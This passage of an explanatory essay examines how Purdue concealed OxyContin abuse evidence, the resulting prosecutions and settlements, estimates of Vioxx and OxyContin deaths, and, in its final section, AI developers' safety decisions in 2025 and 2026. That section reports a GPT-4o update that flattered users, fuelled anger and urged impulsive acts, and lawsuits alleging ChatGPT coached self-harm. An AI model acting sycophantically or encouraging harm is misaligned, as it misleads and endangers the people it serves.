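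Friedman's claim to Congress that Purdue knew of no unusual abuse of MS Contin is even harder to defend. In June 2000 Mark Alfonso, Purdue's vice president of marketing, emailed him about managing MS Contin sales in the Midwest, where Alfonso had heard about abuse "all the time and from everywhere". Some pharmacies refused to stock the drug for fear of robbery, and prosecutors in three states had indicted doctors for overprescribing it. Friedman forwarded the email to Udell and asked, "You want all this chat on email?" When Friedman testified fourteen months later, Udell, who had sent the Sacklers a memo about MS Contin abuse, was there to advise him. Every strong opioid attracts some abuse, so the word "unusual" gives Friedman a defense, but a weak one.

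Purdue had also seen evidence against its claim to doctors that slow release made abuse less likely. In 1998 a Canadian medical journal published a study of black-market drug prices in Vancouver. MS Contin had the highest price of any prescription opioid, and a 30 mg tablet that cost $1 in a pharmacy sold for up to $40. Brian Goldman, a doctor whom Purdue paid as a speaker, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the finding should "ring alarm bells" about slow-release opioids. Purdue didn't send the study to the FDA or tell its representatives about it. A sales official testified that the company instead gave him an older survey to show doctors, which had found that drug abusers weren't attracted to such pills. Purdue told Meier that it had no duty to report the study, which was small, and that everyone already knew people could abuse morphine.

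The executives' best defence is that the authorities were also slow to recognise the problem. Friedman's statement cited two US attorneys whom the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had told in January 2000 that OxyContin abuse did not appear to be a national problem. John Jenkins of the FDA told the same hearing that when his agency approved OxyContin, it had seen no widespread abuse of earlier slow-release opioids. However, as early as 1999 the DEA had helped Maine investigate a ring that was obtaining OxyContin with forged and stolen prescriptions. A DEA official told the House hearing that he had known of the problem earlier than Purdue claimed to, and had assumed Purdue knew too.

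Scattered reports can't show how common abuse is, so Purdue could reasonably have been unsure of its scale. But the reports were much better evidence of the drug's role than case reports of heart attacks were of Vioxx's, because someone who has crushed and snorted a tablet usually knows which drug it was. By 1999 Purdue had a clear safety signal and no study of its own to counter it.

### Why prosecutors wanted felony charges

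The Virginia prosecutors concluded that Purdue had known of significant abuse in OxyContin's first years on sale and had concealed it while promoting the drug as less prone to abuse. They recommended indicting Friedman, Udell and Goldenheim for felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States. Posner (2020) reports in *JUST UNSEALED* that a six-page Justice Department memo of 6 October 2006 also recommended charges of money laundering and mail and wire fraud. All three men could have gone to prison if convicted. Prosecutors did not accuse any of the Sacklers of wrongdoing.

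Purdue's lawyers spent two days that September arguing that the case would collapse in court. They presented evidence that they said proved the executives hadn't known of significant abuse before early 2000. Some weeks later they repeated their case to senior officials in Washington. Purdue's advisers included Rudolph Giuliani, the former mayor of New York. Alice Fisher, who headed the department's criminal division, and other top officials declined to support the indictments. Fisher didn't answer Meier's questions about the decision, so her reasons remain unknown.

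John Brownlee, the US attorney who ran the investigation, testified that the lesser charges were appropriate. But according to the former DEA official Joseph Rannazzisi, Brownlee said privately that he was "outgunned" and had little choice but to settle. *Testimony of The Honorable John L. Brownlee* (Brownlee, 2007) makes the private account believable. His investigators, working from an office with three prosecutors and two support staff, had issued nearly 600 subpoenas, reviewed several million records and interviewed almost 300 people.

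Andrew Good, a lawyer for Goldenheim, said that the government brought no charge of false testimony or concealment "because none of that happened". The emails make this hard to accept as an account of what the executives knew. It is less clear whether a jury would have convicted them. Prosecutors would have had to prove that each man intended to deceive, not just that he had heard about abuse, and Friedman could have sincerely thought the problem was small when he answered Haddox. The question about putting "chat" on email would have been harder to explain to a jury. No court tested this evidence at trial.

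### The 2007 agreement

On 10 May 2007, the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to the felony of misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Friedman, Udell and Goldenheim each pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding, which makes senior officials of a drug company liable for violations that happen under their authority, whether or not they intended them or knew about them. The three could therefore plead guilty and still deny that they had done anything wrong.

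The agreement also left open when they had learned of the abuse. Purdue admitted that it had received reports of abuse from several communities by March 2000. That date is slightly earlier than the one Friedman gave Congress, but later than everything the prosecutors had found dating from 1997 to 1999.

The payments came to $634.5 million. U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding* (2007) lists the main ones:

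| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Forfeited to the United States | $276.1 million |
| To government health programs, for false claims | $160 million |
| Set aside for private lawsuits | $130 million |
| To Virginia's prescription monitoring and fraud programs | $25.3 million |
| Criminal fine on the company, the legal maximum | $0.5 million |
| From the three executives | $34.5 million |

Friedman paid the most of the three, $19 million. Each also received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. According to a later account in Time, Senator Arlen Specter asked why they had been allowed to plead to a misdemeanor when the company had admitted a felony. Brownlee replied that sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, and that prison would be unusual for first offenders who had pleaded guilty to a crime that didn't require proof of intent. His answer fairly explains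 the sentence but not why they were charged with a misdemeanor.

Other critics thought the government had been either too lenient or too harsh. Public Citizen (2007), a consumer group, complained that the case covered only the years up to 2001, although Purdue kept misbranding the drug after that, and that the government had recovered too little of the profit. Sally Satel, a doctor at the American Enterprise Institute, feared that prosecutors were demonizing a useful drug and that pain patients would find it harder to get treatment. A former US attorney for Maine wrote to the judge that prosecuting the executives was an unusual use of discretion. Brownlee didn't name the writer, but it was probably Jay McCloskey, who had warned Maine's doctors about OxyContin in February 2000 and was a consultant to Purdue by 2002, according to *Statement of Dr. Paul D. Goldenheim* (2002).

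The most consequential part of the agreement was that it spared Purdue Pharma, the affiliate that would go on selling OxyContin. Purdue Frederick was convicted of a felony and then excluded from government health programs, while Purdue Pharma signed a non-prosecution agreement. Corporate Crime Reporter noticed that the non-prosecution agreement also protected more than 200 other affiliated companies and that no mainstream coverage had mentioned it. The exclusion probably cost the owners little, because Purdue Frederick may have had hardly any government business. Excluding Purdue Pharma as well could have cut off pain patients who depended on its drugs, which was a reason to spare it. In exchange, Purdue Pharma accepted five years of compliance rules and independent reviews under an agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services.

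### The crush-resistant tablet

In 2001, members of Congress asked whether Purdue could make OxyContin harder to abuse. Goldenheim answered that the company was trying to add a second drug that blocks the effects of opioids. One candidate, naloxone, does little when swallowed but blocks the high when injected, so it would have deterred people from injecting OxyContin, though not from chewing it. Another, naltrexone, also works by mouth, but it was difficult to include enough to block the high without reducing the pain relief. Purdue hoped to apply for approval of the naloxone version in 2002, and Goldenheim told the Senate that the company would have spent over $100 million on abuse-resistant painkillers by the end of that year.

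In August 2010, Purdue finally replaced the original tablet with one that was hard to crush and turned into a thick gel when wet, which made it difficult to snort or inject. The new tablet contained no blocking drug, and it did nothing to stop people from swallowing too many.

Critics say Purdue had a commercial motive for the change. Patents on the original tablet were due to expire in 2013, after which other companies could have sold cheap copies. The new tablet had its own patents. In April 2013 the FDA decided that Purdue had withdrawn the original for safety reasons and refused to approve copies of it, so the change that made the drug harder to abuse also protected Purdue from competition. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, which traced OxyContin itself to the expiry of MS Contin's patents, gives this explanation in its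 title.

The commercial motive is plausible, but it can't be the only one. Purdue was working on abuse-resistant opioids long before 2010, and by 2001 public anger over OxyContin had given it an obvious reason to do so. A safety improvement also has value even if profit motivated it. Still, it is fair to ask why the change took nine more years. Part of the reason is probably technical, because the first approach was hard to get right, but Purdue knew throughout that time that people could crush the tablet it was selling.

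### Selling to the heaviest prescribers

James Greenwood, who chaired the 2001 House hearing, asked the executives about a local doctor named Paolino, who had written about 1,200 OxyContin prescriptions in five months. Purdue bought pharmacy data that showed how much each doctor prescribed, and used the data to judge whether its marketing was working. Greenwood wanted to know why Purdue hadn't also used the data to find doctors like Paolino, whom a pharmacist had noticed with much rougher information. Friedman replied that writing many prescriptions does not by itself show that a doctor is doing something wrong.

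A cancer specialist may prescribe a great deal of OxyContin for good reasons. But the doctors who prescribe the most are also the most valuable to a sales force, so a company can use a list of these doctors either to find new sales or to detect diversion to the illegal market. In its first years of dealing with the crisis, Purdue made some use of its information to address diversion. It trained representatives to focus on preventing abuse in 100 high-risk counties, and Goldenheim said their goal there was not to sell OxyContin.

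OxyContin's sales began to decline after 2010, and Purdue again used the list as a sales tool. In 2013 the consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue to focus its sales visits on the most frequent prescribers. Documents in a Massachusetts lawsuit, quoted by NPR, describe a campaign to "turbocharge the sales engine". According to the Justice Department, Purdue intensified its marketing to doctors who already wrote 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as their peers. Purdue and its consultants also developed a plan to pay insurers thousands of dollars each time a patient became addicted or overdosed, but they never carried it out. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to end federal investigations into its work for Purdue.

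Members of the Sackler family sat on Purdue's board and appear to have controlled the company closely. In 2010 Richard Sackler, who thought the executives' sales targets were too low, told them that he was disappointed and that the board would settle the matter. A consultant's 2013 memo described family members as the only decision-makers at a key meeting. In 2017 a senior executive wrote that the family was acting as the "de-facto CEO". The Justice Department alleged that five of the Sacklers, including Richard, had approved the push toward the heaviest prescribers.

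Purdue's staff sent the directors reassuring reports. For the second quarter of 2013, they told the board that the company remained in a state of "effective compliance" and had no significant problems to report. Directors later offered this document in their defence. It is some evidence that they believed the company was obeying the law. But the Sacklers were also pressing the same staff for higher sales, and a board in that position should probably expect good news whether or not it is true.

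In a lawsuit, Tennessee alleged that Purdue's sales representatives kept visiting prescribers after noting armed guards in waiting rooms, long lines and patients who paid cash, all signs that a doctor is selling prescriptions. According to Mother Jones, they made 48 calls on two prescribers after police had told the company that the pair were responsible for a lot of diversion. *Tennessee Attorneys Reveal Call Logs of OxyContin Sales Reps*, a report by the local public radio station WPLN, describes 31 visits to another doctor after he had lost his licence. Purdue had little to gain from a doctor who couldn't prescribe, so those visits may have resulted more from careless checking than from greed. The state chose these examples as the plaintiff, so they can't show how often such visits happened.

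### The second guilty plea

In November 2020 Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three federal felonies. The company admitted that it had:

- told the DEA that it had an effective program to prevent diversion, when in fact it was marketing opioids to doctors it had reason to suspect
- paid doctors, through a program that hired them as speakers, to prescribe more of its opioids
- paid a company that sold electronic medical records software to show doctors prompts that encouraged opioid prescriptions.

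The false assurances mattered because the DEA relies on manufacturers to watch for diversion and limits how much of a drug like oxycodone they may make. The agency already had some reason to distrust Purdue, because a DEA investigation had found its records of controlled drugs inaccurate, though Purdue then took steps to correct this (Department of Justice, 2004). The prompts appeared in patients' records on devices that doctors used in their practice. The doctors did not know that Purdue was paying for the prompts, which looked like neutral medical advice and lacked the obvious sales motive of a representative's visit.

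The Department of Justice charged that the conspiracy against the DEA began in May 2007, the month of the first guilty plea. Its first five years therefore overlapped with the compliance agreement that was supposed to keep Purdue within the law. Brownlee had predicted that convicting three top executives would be a strong warning to others in the industry, but the convictions do not seem to have deterred even Purdue.

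The 2020 settlement included $8.3 billion in fines, forfeitures and civil penalties, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million of this from Purdue, less than 3%. (The Sacklers paid a separate civil penalty of the same amount.) Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and any money paid to the federal government would have been unavailable to the states, towns and families who were suing. It was therefore reasonable to forgive most of the debt in exchange for a settlement with them, but this made the $8.3 billion mostly symbolic. John Coffee, an expert on corporate crime at Columbia University, called it "illusory" because the owners had already stripped the company of its assets.

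The Sacklers had taken about $10.7 billion out of Purdue between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half went on taxes for the business. In a 2014 email, Jonathan Sackler had proposed "smart milking" of the company as its legal problems grew. The Justice Department alleged that some of the family's transfers were fraudulent. The family denied this and said its members had "acted ethically and lawfully", and the settlement did not require them to admit wrongdoing. The government charged no individuals, and the Justice Department promised in the plea agreement not to bring further criminal charges against the company over its opioids.

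### The Supreme Court and the Sacklers' settlement

States had begun suing the Sacklers personally. The Vermont Attorney General (2019), for example, sought civil penalties over deceptive marketing. In 2019 the family offered roughly $3 billion of its own money to settle the opioid lawsuits, and later raised the offer to about $6 billion. In return, the bankruptcy plan would have protected family members from all such civil lawsuits, including those brought by people who had not agreed to give up their claims.

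In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that plan by five votes to four. Bankruptcy law lets a debtor escape old claims after handing over nearly everything it owns to its creditors. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy or made all their assets available to creditors, and the majority found nothing in the law that let a court give them the same protection against people who objected. The four dissenting judges thought the law did allow it, and warned that without the deal victims might get nothing, because lawsuits against the family would be slow, expensive and uncertain.

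That fear did not come true, though victims had to wait longer. Under the settlement that followed, the Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years, and only people who accept the deal lose the right to sue them. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma* lists payments of $1.5 billion at the start, $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in May 2029. These total $2.9 billion, or about 40% of the maximum.

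Most of the money goes to governments to deal with the opioid crisis. Individual victims or their survivors can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each if they can prove the victim had a prescription. Alexis Pluis, a mother from upstate New York whose son died in 2014, told the sentencing court that she expected nothing because she couldn't find his 23-year-old medical records.

### Sentencing, dissolution and Knoa Pharma

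Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026 in Newark, New Jersey, for the crimes it had admitted in 2020. AP reported that she listened to victims for about five hours, and that many asked her to reject the negotiated sentence. She accepted it, but called Purdue's conduct a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". When lawyers told her that the Sacklers needed 15 years to pay because they had to sell other businesses, she suggested that the family simply preferred to pay out of future money. Steve Miller, the chairman who had led Purdue through bankruptcy, apologized on the company's behalf.

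Arleo also blamed the government for approving OxyContin and then missing signs that people were abusing it, and she criticized prosecutors for not bringing charges. She said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling the same pills, but "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence".

The prosecutors' evidence gives the first criticism some support. In May 1996, Richard Sackler and Udell received an article about extracting morphine from MS Contin. The article was already old, so the FDA could probably have found it before approving OxyContin in December 1995. As for the second criticism, the Justice Department had its best opportunity in 2006, when its own prosecutors wanted to charge three executives with felonies. Whatever the verdict, a trial would have made the evidence public 12 years before the *New York Times* did.

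Purdue shut down on 1 May 2026, and a new company, Knoa Pharma, took over its business the same day. A nonprofit foundation owns Knoa. The Sacklers have no part in the company and may not sell opioids in the United States. Knoa still makes opioids, but a court order forbids it to market them, to lobby, or to base anyone's pay on opioid sales. An independent monitor, the former Montana governor Steve Bullock, checks that it complies.

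These rules remove the incentives that did the most damage at Purdue, where bonuses made up more than half of an average representative's pay in 2001. But the foundation and state, local and tribal governments still have a financial interest in opioid sales, because they receive Knoa's surplus for treating addiction and preventing overdoses. In 2020, two dozen state attorneys general objected to a similar arrangement because it would give governments a long-term stake in an opioid maker. The danger is probably small while Knoa can't promote its drugs, but the governments that receive the money will also have some influence over how strictly that ban is enforced.

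The settlement also provides for a public archive of about 30 million internal documents. Researchers can already read some of Purdue's papers in the UCSF Industry Documents Library (2023), including board reports and McKinsey presentations that a House committee released in 2020 and 2021. The larger archive could help answer questions the two guilty pleas left open, such as who drafted the label's sentence about abuse liability and what the directors knew about the doctors on their list.

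## How many people the two drugs harmed

The guilty pleas and settlements did not establish how many people either drug harmed. Nobody can count the victims of Vioxx one by one, because a heart attack that the drug caused looks like any other.

The number of case reports is a poor measure of how many people Vioxx harmed. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, found 2,422 reports of heart attacks on Vioxx in the World Health Organization's collection of suspected side effects. About 93% of these heart attacks happened before Merck withdrew the drug, but people reported them only after warnings about the risk had gone out. Publicity and lawsuits probably prompted many of the reports. To estimate the toll, researchers have instead multiplied the extra risk by the number of people who took the drug.

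### Graham's estimate for Vioxx

The best-known estimate comes from *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005). David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his team used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health plan with 6 million members in California. Among 1.4 million people who had filled a prescription for an NSAID, they found 8,143 who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death. They compared each case with up to four people of the same age and sex who had had neither.

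Patients on Vioxx had 1.59 times the risk of patients on Celebrex (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). Above 25 mg a day, they had 3.58 times the risk, but the interval is wide (1.27 to 10.11) because only 18 people in the comparison were taking that much. Naproxen again showed no sign of protecting the heart.

The estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease appears near the end of the same article, but it doesn't use these results. Graham and colleagues took their relative risks from Merck's own trials, 5 for high doses (VIGOR) and 2 for standard doses (APPROVe, the polyp trial). The calculation can be reconstructed like this:

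- US pharmacies dispensed about 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions from 1999 to September 2004, and 17.6% were for high doses.
- The article doesn't give the length of a prescription, but an average of 25 days reproduces its result. That makes about 1.29 million patient-years at high doses and 6.02 million at standard doses.
- Without Vioxx, these patients would have had between 7.9 and 12.4 serious heart events per 1,000 patient-years. The lower rate comes from the large stomach trial of Celebrex and the higher one from a study of Tennessee Medicaid patients.
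- A relative risk of 5 adds four times the background rate, and a relative risk of 2 adds the background rate once. At the lower rate, that is 40,600 extra cases at high doses and 47,600 at standard doses, or about 88,000.
- At the higher rate, the same sum gives about 138,000.

The Senate Finance Committee heard that 20 million Americans had reportedly taken Vioxx. If so, the average user took it for only four or five months, and the estimate implies one extra heart attack or sudden death for every 140 to 230 users.

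### How much the assumptions matter

The total is proportional to the background rate, which is one of the least certain inputs. The Medicaid patients in the Tennessee study were aged 50 to 84, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, and Medicaid patients are poorer and often sicker than average. The rate in Graham's own Kaiser data was only 3.5 per 1,000 patient-years, less than half the lowest rate he used. The Kaiser rate is probably too low for Vioxx users, who were older than the ibuprofen users who made up most of the Kaiser group.

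The relative risks are also uncertain. If naproxen is protective, the relative risk of 5 from VIGOR is too high. Graham and colleagues compared Vioxx users with people who had stopped taking NSAIDs and found relative risks of 1.23 for standard doses, which was not statistically significant, and 3.00 for high doses. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the reconstructed estimate.

| Assumption | Excess cases |
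|---|---|
| As in the article | 88,000 to 138,000 |
| Naproxen protects the heart as well as aspirin | 73,000 to 115,000 |
| Background rate from the Kaiser data | 40,000 |
| Relative risks from the Kaiser data, compared with past NSAID users | 31,000 to 49,000 |
| Extra heart attacks per patient-year as observed in APPROVe (4.1 per 1,000) and VIGOR (5.9 per 1,000) | 32,500 |

The lower figures have problems too. People in trials tend to be healthier than ordinary patients, and the last row leaves out sudden cardiac deaths. But it seems safer to say that Vioxx caused tens of thousands of heart attacks in the United States than to say it caused 100,000.

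All of these figures assume that the risk began soon after patients started the drug. If it had begun only after 18 months, as Merck claimed, most users would have stopped before they were in any danger. Graham and colleagues noted that patients on standard doses had taken Vioxx for an average of only 113 days before their heart attack or sudden death. This is weak evidence of an early risk, because if most people took the drug briefly, heart attacks that it didn't cause would also have come early. The later analyses of APPROVe are better evidence that the risk began before 18 months.

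The count also depends on what patients would have taken instead. In an earlier FDA memo, Graham estimated that there were 27,785 more heart attacks and sudden deaths from 1999 to 2003 than there would have been with Celebrex, according to PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he called this estimate "extremely conservative". If Celebrex also harms the heart, as its polyp trial suggested, the estimate understates the harm compared with taking no drug.

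### Figures that later writers got wrong

The headline of ConsumerAffairs' *FDA Estimates Vioxx Caused 27,785 Deaths* is wrong. The number included heart attacks that people survived, as the article's first sentence makes clear, and it was Graham's estimate, not an official FDA finding. His managers had resisted his conclusions, and one of his co-authors complained of efforts to delay publication, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*.

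McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, credits the 2005 article with an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. But the article's estimate is 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious coronary heart disease, and the article gives no number of deaths. It reports only that 44% of such cases are fatal nationally, so probably many of the excess cases were fatal too.

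Graham told the Senate that 30% to 40% of the victims had probably died, which would be about 26,000 to 56,000 people. In the Kaiser data, 27% of cases were fatal, which would mean 24,000 to 38,000 deaths. Any death toll is less certain than the number of heart attacks because Merck's placebo-controlled trials gave conflicting results on deaths.

### Why OxyContin needed a different method

Trials could measure the harm from Vioxx because it happened within a few years to patients who took the drug as directed. OxyContin also killed people who were never patients, including some who bought or stole tablets prescribed to someone else. A trial of patients would miss those deaths. It would probably also end too early, since one study of people who injected drugs found a median of 7.7 years between the first injection and death.

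Purdue could still have run trials to measure withdrawal, addiction among patients, and how much drug users liked the slow-release tablet. But those trials couldn't have shown what happened when thousands of doctors in a state began prescribing OxyContin. Researchers had to compare similar places that had received different amounts of the drug to find that out.

Alpert, Evans and colleagues based their 2021 study, *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, on the three-part prescription forms that had worried Purdue's focus groups. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, five states required these triplicate forms: California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas. Purdue's consultants had advised the company to stay out of those states.

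In 2000, the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. The difference lasted until at least 2016, even though all five states had dropped their forms by 2004. Because Purdue targeted the heaviest prescribers, states that started with little OxyContin continued to get less marketing. From 2013 to 2016, payments to doctors to promote OxyContin were 44% to 71% higher per person in the other states.

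Before 1996, overdose deaths had followed similar trends in both groups, and the triplicate states actually had the higher death rate. Within a few years the order reversed. Alpert and colleagues measured how much more the death rate rose in the other states than in the triplicate states, a method called difference-in-differences:

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | Increase over the expected rate |
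|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001 to 2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011 to 2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

In the first period, the actual rate was about 5.5, which is 1.3, or 31%, higher than the expected rate of 4.2. Over the whole period, the other states would have had an estimated 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths if they had required triplicate forms in 1996.

### What else could explain the difference

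Five states is a small group, and they might have had fewer deaths for some other reason. Alpert and colleagues tested several possibilities:

- **Other opioids:** The supply of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms did not cover, was almost identical in the two groups.
- **Size and location:** The gap remained when they compared only the largest states, only urban counties, or only states in the same region.
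- **Other drug policies:** States with different prescription monitoring systems in 1996 did not have the same slow growth in deaths.
- **Chance:** No other combination of five states had such low growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

Indiana and Michigan offer a way to test whether the marketing mattered or just the forms. Both states had dropped triplicate prescription forms in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch. Overdose deaths there rose about as fast as in states that had never used the forms. This suggests that cautious prescribing habits left over from the forms could not protect a state once Purdue began selling there.

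That is good evidence for the role of marketing, but it comes from only two states, and nobody has state-by-state figures for Purdue's marketing in 1996. Idaho doesn't fit the pattern well, since it took up OxyContin faster than the other four triplicate states but still had slow growth in overdose deaths. The two groups of states had also begun to diverge in suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths before 1996. The results after 2010 are the most exposed to other influences. If fentanyl reached some triplicate states late for reasons unrelated to OxyContin, the study would attribute too many deaths to Purdue.

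### The 2010 tablet and the move to heroin

Before Purdue replaced the original OxyContin with the crush-resistant tablet in 2010, the two groups of states differed mainly in deaths from prescription opioids. Heroin deaths then rose faster in the states without triplicate forms, though this difference was not statistically significant. A sharp difference in deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs appeared in 2014.

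Alpert and colleagues describe two earlier studies that looked at the change more directly, one by Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula in 2018 and one by William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power in 2019. Heroin deaths grew much faster after the change in states where more people had misused OxyContin before 2010. Fentanyl deaths later grew faster in these states too, as fentanyl entered the heroin supply. The studies compared states and did not follow individual users, many of whom probably switched to other oxycodone pills instead of heroin. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, because all four people who wrote the triplicate study had worked on one of these two papers.

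If the studies are right, a real safety improvement led some people to switch to a more dangerous drug. It would be unfair to blame Purdue for making the tablet safer, but the switch to heroin was so deadly partly because many people had become dependent on the original tablet, and fewer would have been if Purdue had changed it earlier. Without the new tablet, people would have kept crushing and injecting the old one, and new users would have joined them. The rise in heroin deaths therefore doesn't show that the change caused more deaths than it prevented.

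### How much of the epidemic was Purdue's doing

There are serious reasons to doubt that OxyContin was the main cause of the epidemic. It made up a small share of opioid prescriptions, and doctors prescribed hydrocodone combinations such as Vicodin far more often. Heroin and illegally made fentanyl later became the main causes of death, and many of the people who died had never been prescribed OxyContin. A Purdue lawyer quoted by Alpert and colleagues blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who supplied the drug illegally.

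OxyContin's share of prescriptions is a poor measure of harm because one OxyContin tablet could contain many times as much oxycodone as an ordinary pill. OxyContin also seems to have increased demand for its competitors. After 1996, Medicaid prescriptions for other oxycodone products rose faster in states without triplicate forms than in states with them. Hydrocodone can't explain the gap in deaths between the two groups of states, since both received the same amount per person, but it may have caused many deaths in both.

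The later deaths from heroin and fentanyl are harder to attribute. About half of the extra deaths in the triplicate study came after 2010, so the total depends heavily on whether Purdue is responsible for the deaths of people who had moved on from its pills to other drugs. Purdue shares the blame for those deaths with drug dealers, distributors and careless doctors.

Opioid overdoses killed almost 500,000 Americans between 1999 and about 2019, but Purdue was not responsible for all of those deaths. The triplicate study implies 3.16 extra opioid deaths per 100,000 people a year in the states without the forms. Those states had roughly 200 million people, so that is about 140,000 deaths over 22 years. This excludes any deaths that OxyContin caused in the triplicate states, which also received some of the drug. To cover the whole country, Alpert and colleagues extrapolated to a world without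 OxyContin and concluded that its introduction explains 79% of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996. This estimate is much more speculative because no state went without the drug.

Even the 140,000 figure estimates the effect of greater exposure to OxyContin, not the effect of Purdue's lies. An honest company would also have promoted an approved painkiller, and some of its customers would have become addicted. Nobody has measured how many deaths resulted from the false claims alone. Graham's estimate for Vioxx has the same limitation. It covers every prescription since 1999, including those written before VIGOR and those for patients who would have accepted the risk if Merck had disclosed it.

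## AI developers' safety decisions under commercial pressure, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders know much less about how frontier AI developers judge the safety of their products than about how Merck and Purdue did, because those companies' files came out in court. As of early December 2026, most of the public evidence about AI developers came from their own statements, journalists' sources and complaints in unfinished lawsuits. No court has found that an AI developer suppressed evidence of harm in any of these episodes.

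### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

Developers adjust a model's behaviour partly by rewarding it during training for answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited sycophancy.

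Before the launch, the model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh those testers' impressions against the good test results and user feedback. It launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision. It did not name any individual who made the choice.

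The user trial could not have settled the question. Users tend to enjoy sycophancy, at least at first, so in a trial that measures whether they like the model, the fault will show up as an improvement. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only relevant evidence.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A day later it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account followed on 2 May, a week after the launch. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found the first explanation thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. OpenAI also announced new rules:

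- It would block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.
- It would give more weight to testers who simply talk to the model.
- It would add sycophancy to its standard tests.
- It would announce even small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### What OpenAI wanted from its users

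OpenAI disclosed little in its account about what it stood to gain. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that people in the user trial had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily with the new version, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found this version too eager to keep conversations going. If so, the testers' warning was more specific than "slightly off", and it concerned the same quality that made people more likely to return.

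The same article described an October 2025 message to staff in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said competition was fiercer than ever and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore still trying to increase daily use after learning that a harmful change can raise it. The goal came six months after the April update, so it can't explain that launch.

OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, not by how long they spent on it. The two statements are compatible, since someone can return every day for brief and useful help. But someone who is becoming dependent on the chatbot also returns every day, and a count of daily users doesn't distinguish between them.

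Families have alleged that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They later alleged that the company had loosened its rules for conversations about suicide to keep people using ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

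Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. More than 30 other lawsuits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. These cases may eventually reveal internal documents on what the company knew about the effect of its engagement goals.

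### The dispute over economic research

The allegation closest to suppression concerns economic research, not a dangerous product. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues as he left that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company.

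According to WIRED, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that a company releasing AI should build solutions as well as publish research about problems. OpenAI told WIRED that its economists did rigorous work, including on where disruption might occur, and that it had expanded the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

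OpenAI had an interest in the results because forecasts of mass unemployment invite regulation and alarm customers. Kwon's message is also compatible with the complaint, since a company can sincerely prefer solutions and still end up publishing mainly good news. But the allegation is about a general reluctance more than a particular blocked study, and much of it came from people WIRED did not name. To test it, outsiders would need a list of what the team had started and found, and what OpenAI had released.

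### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

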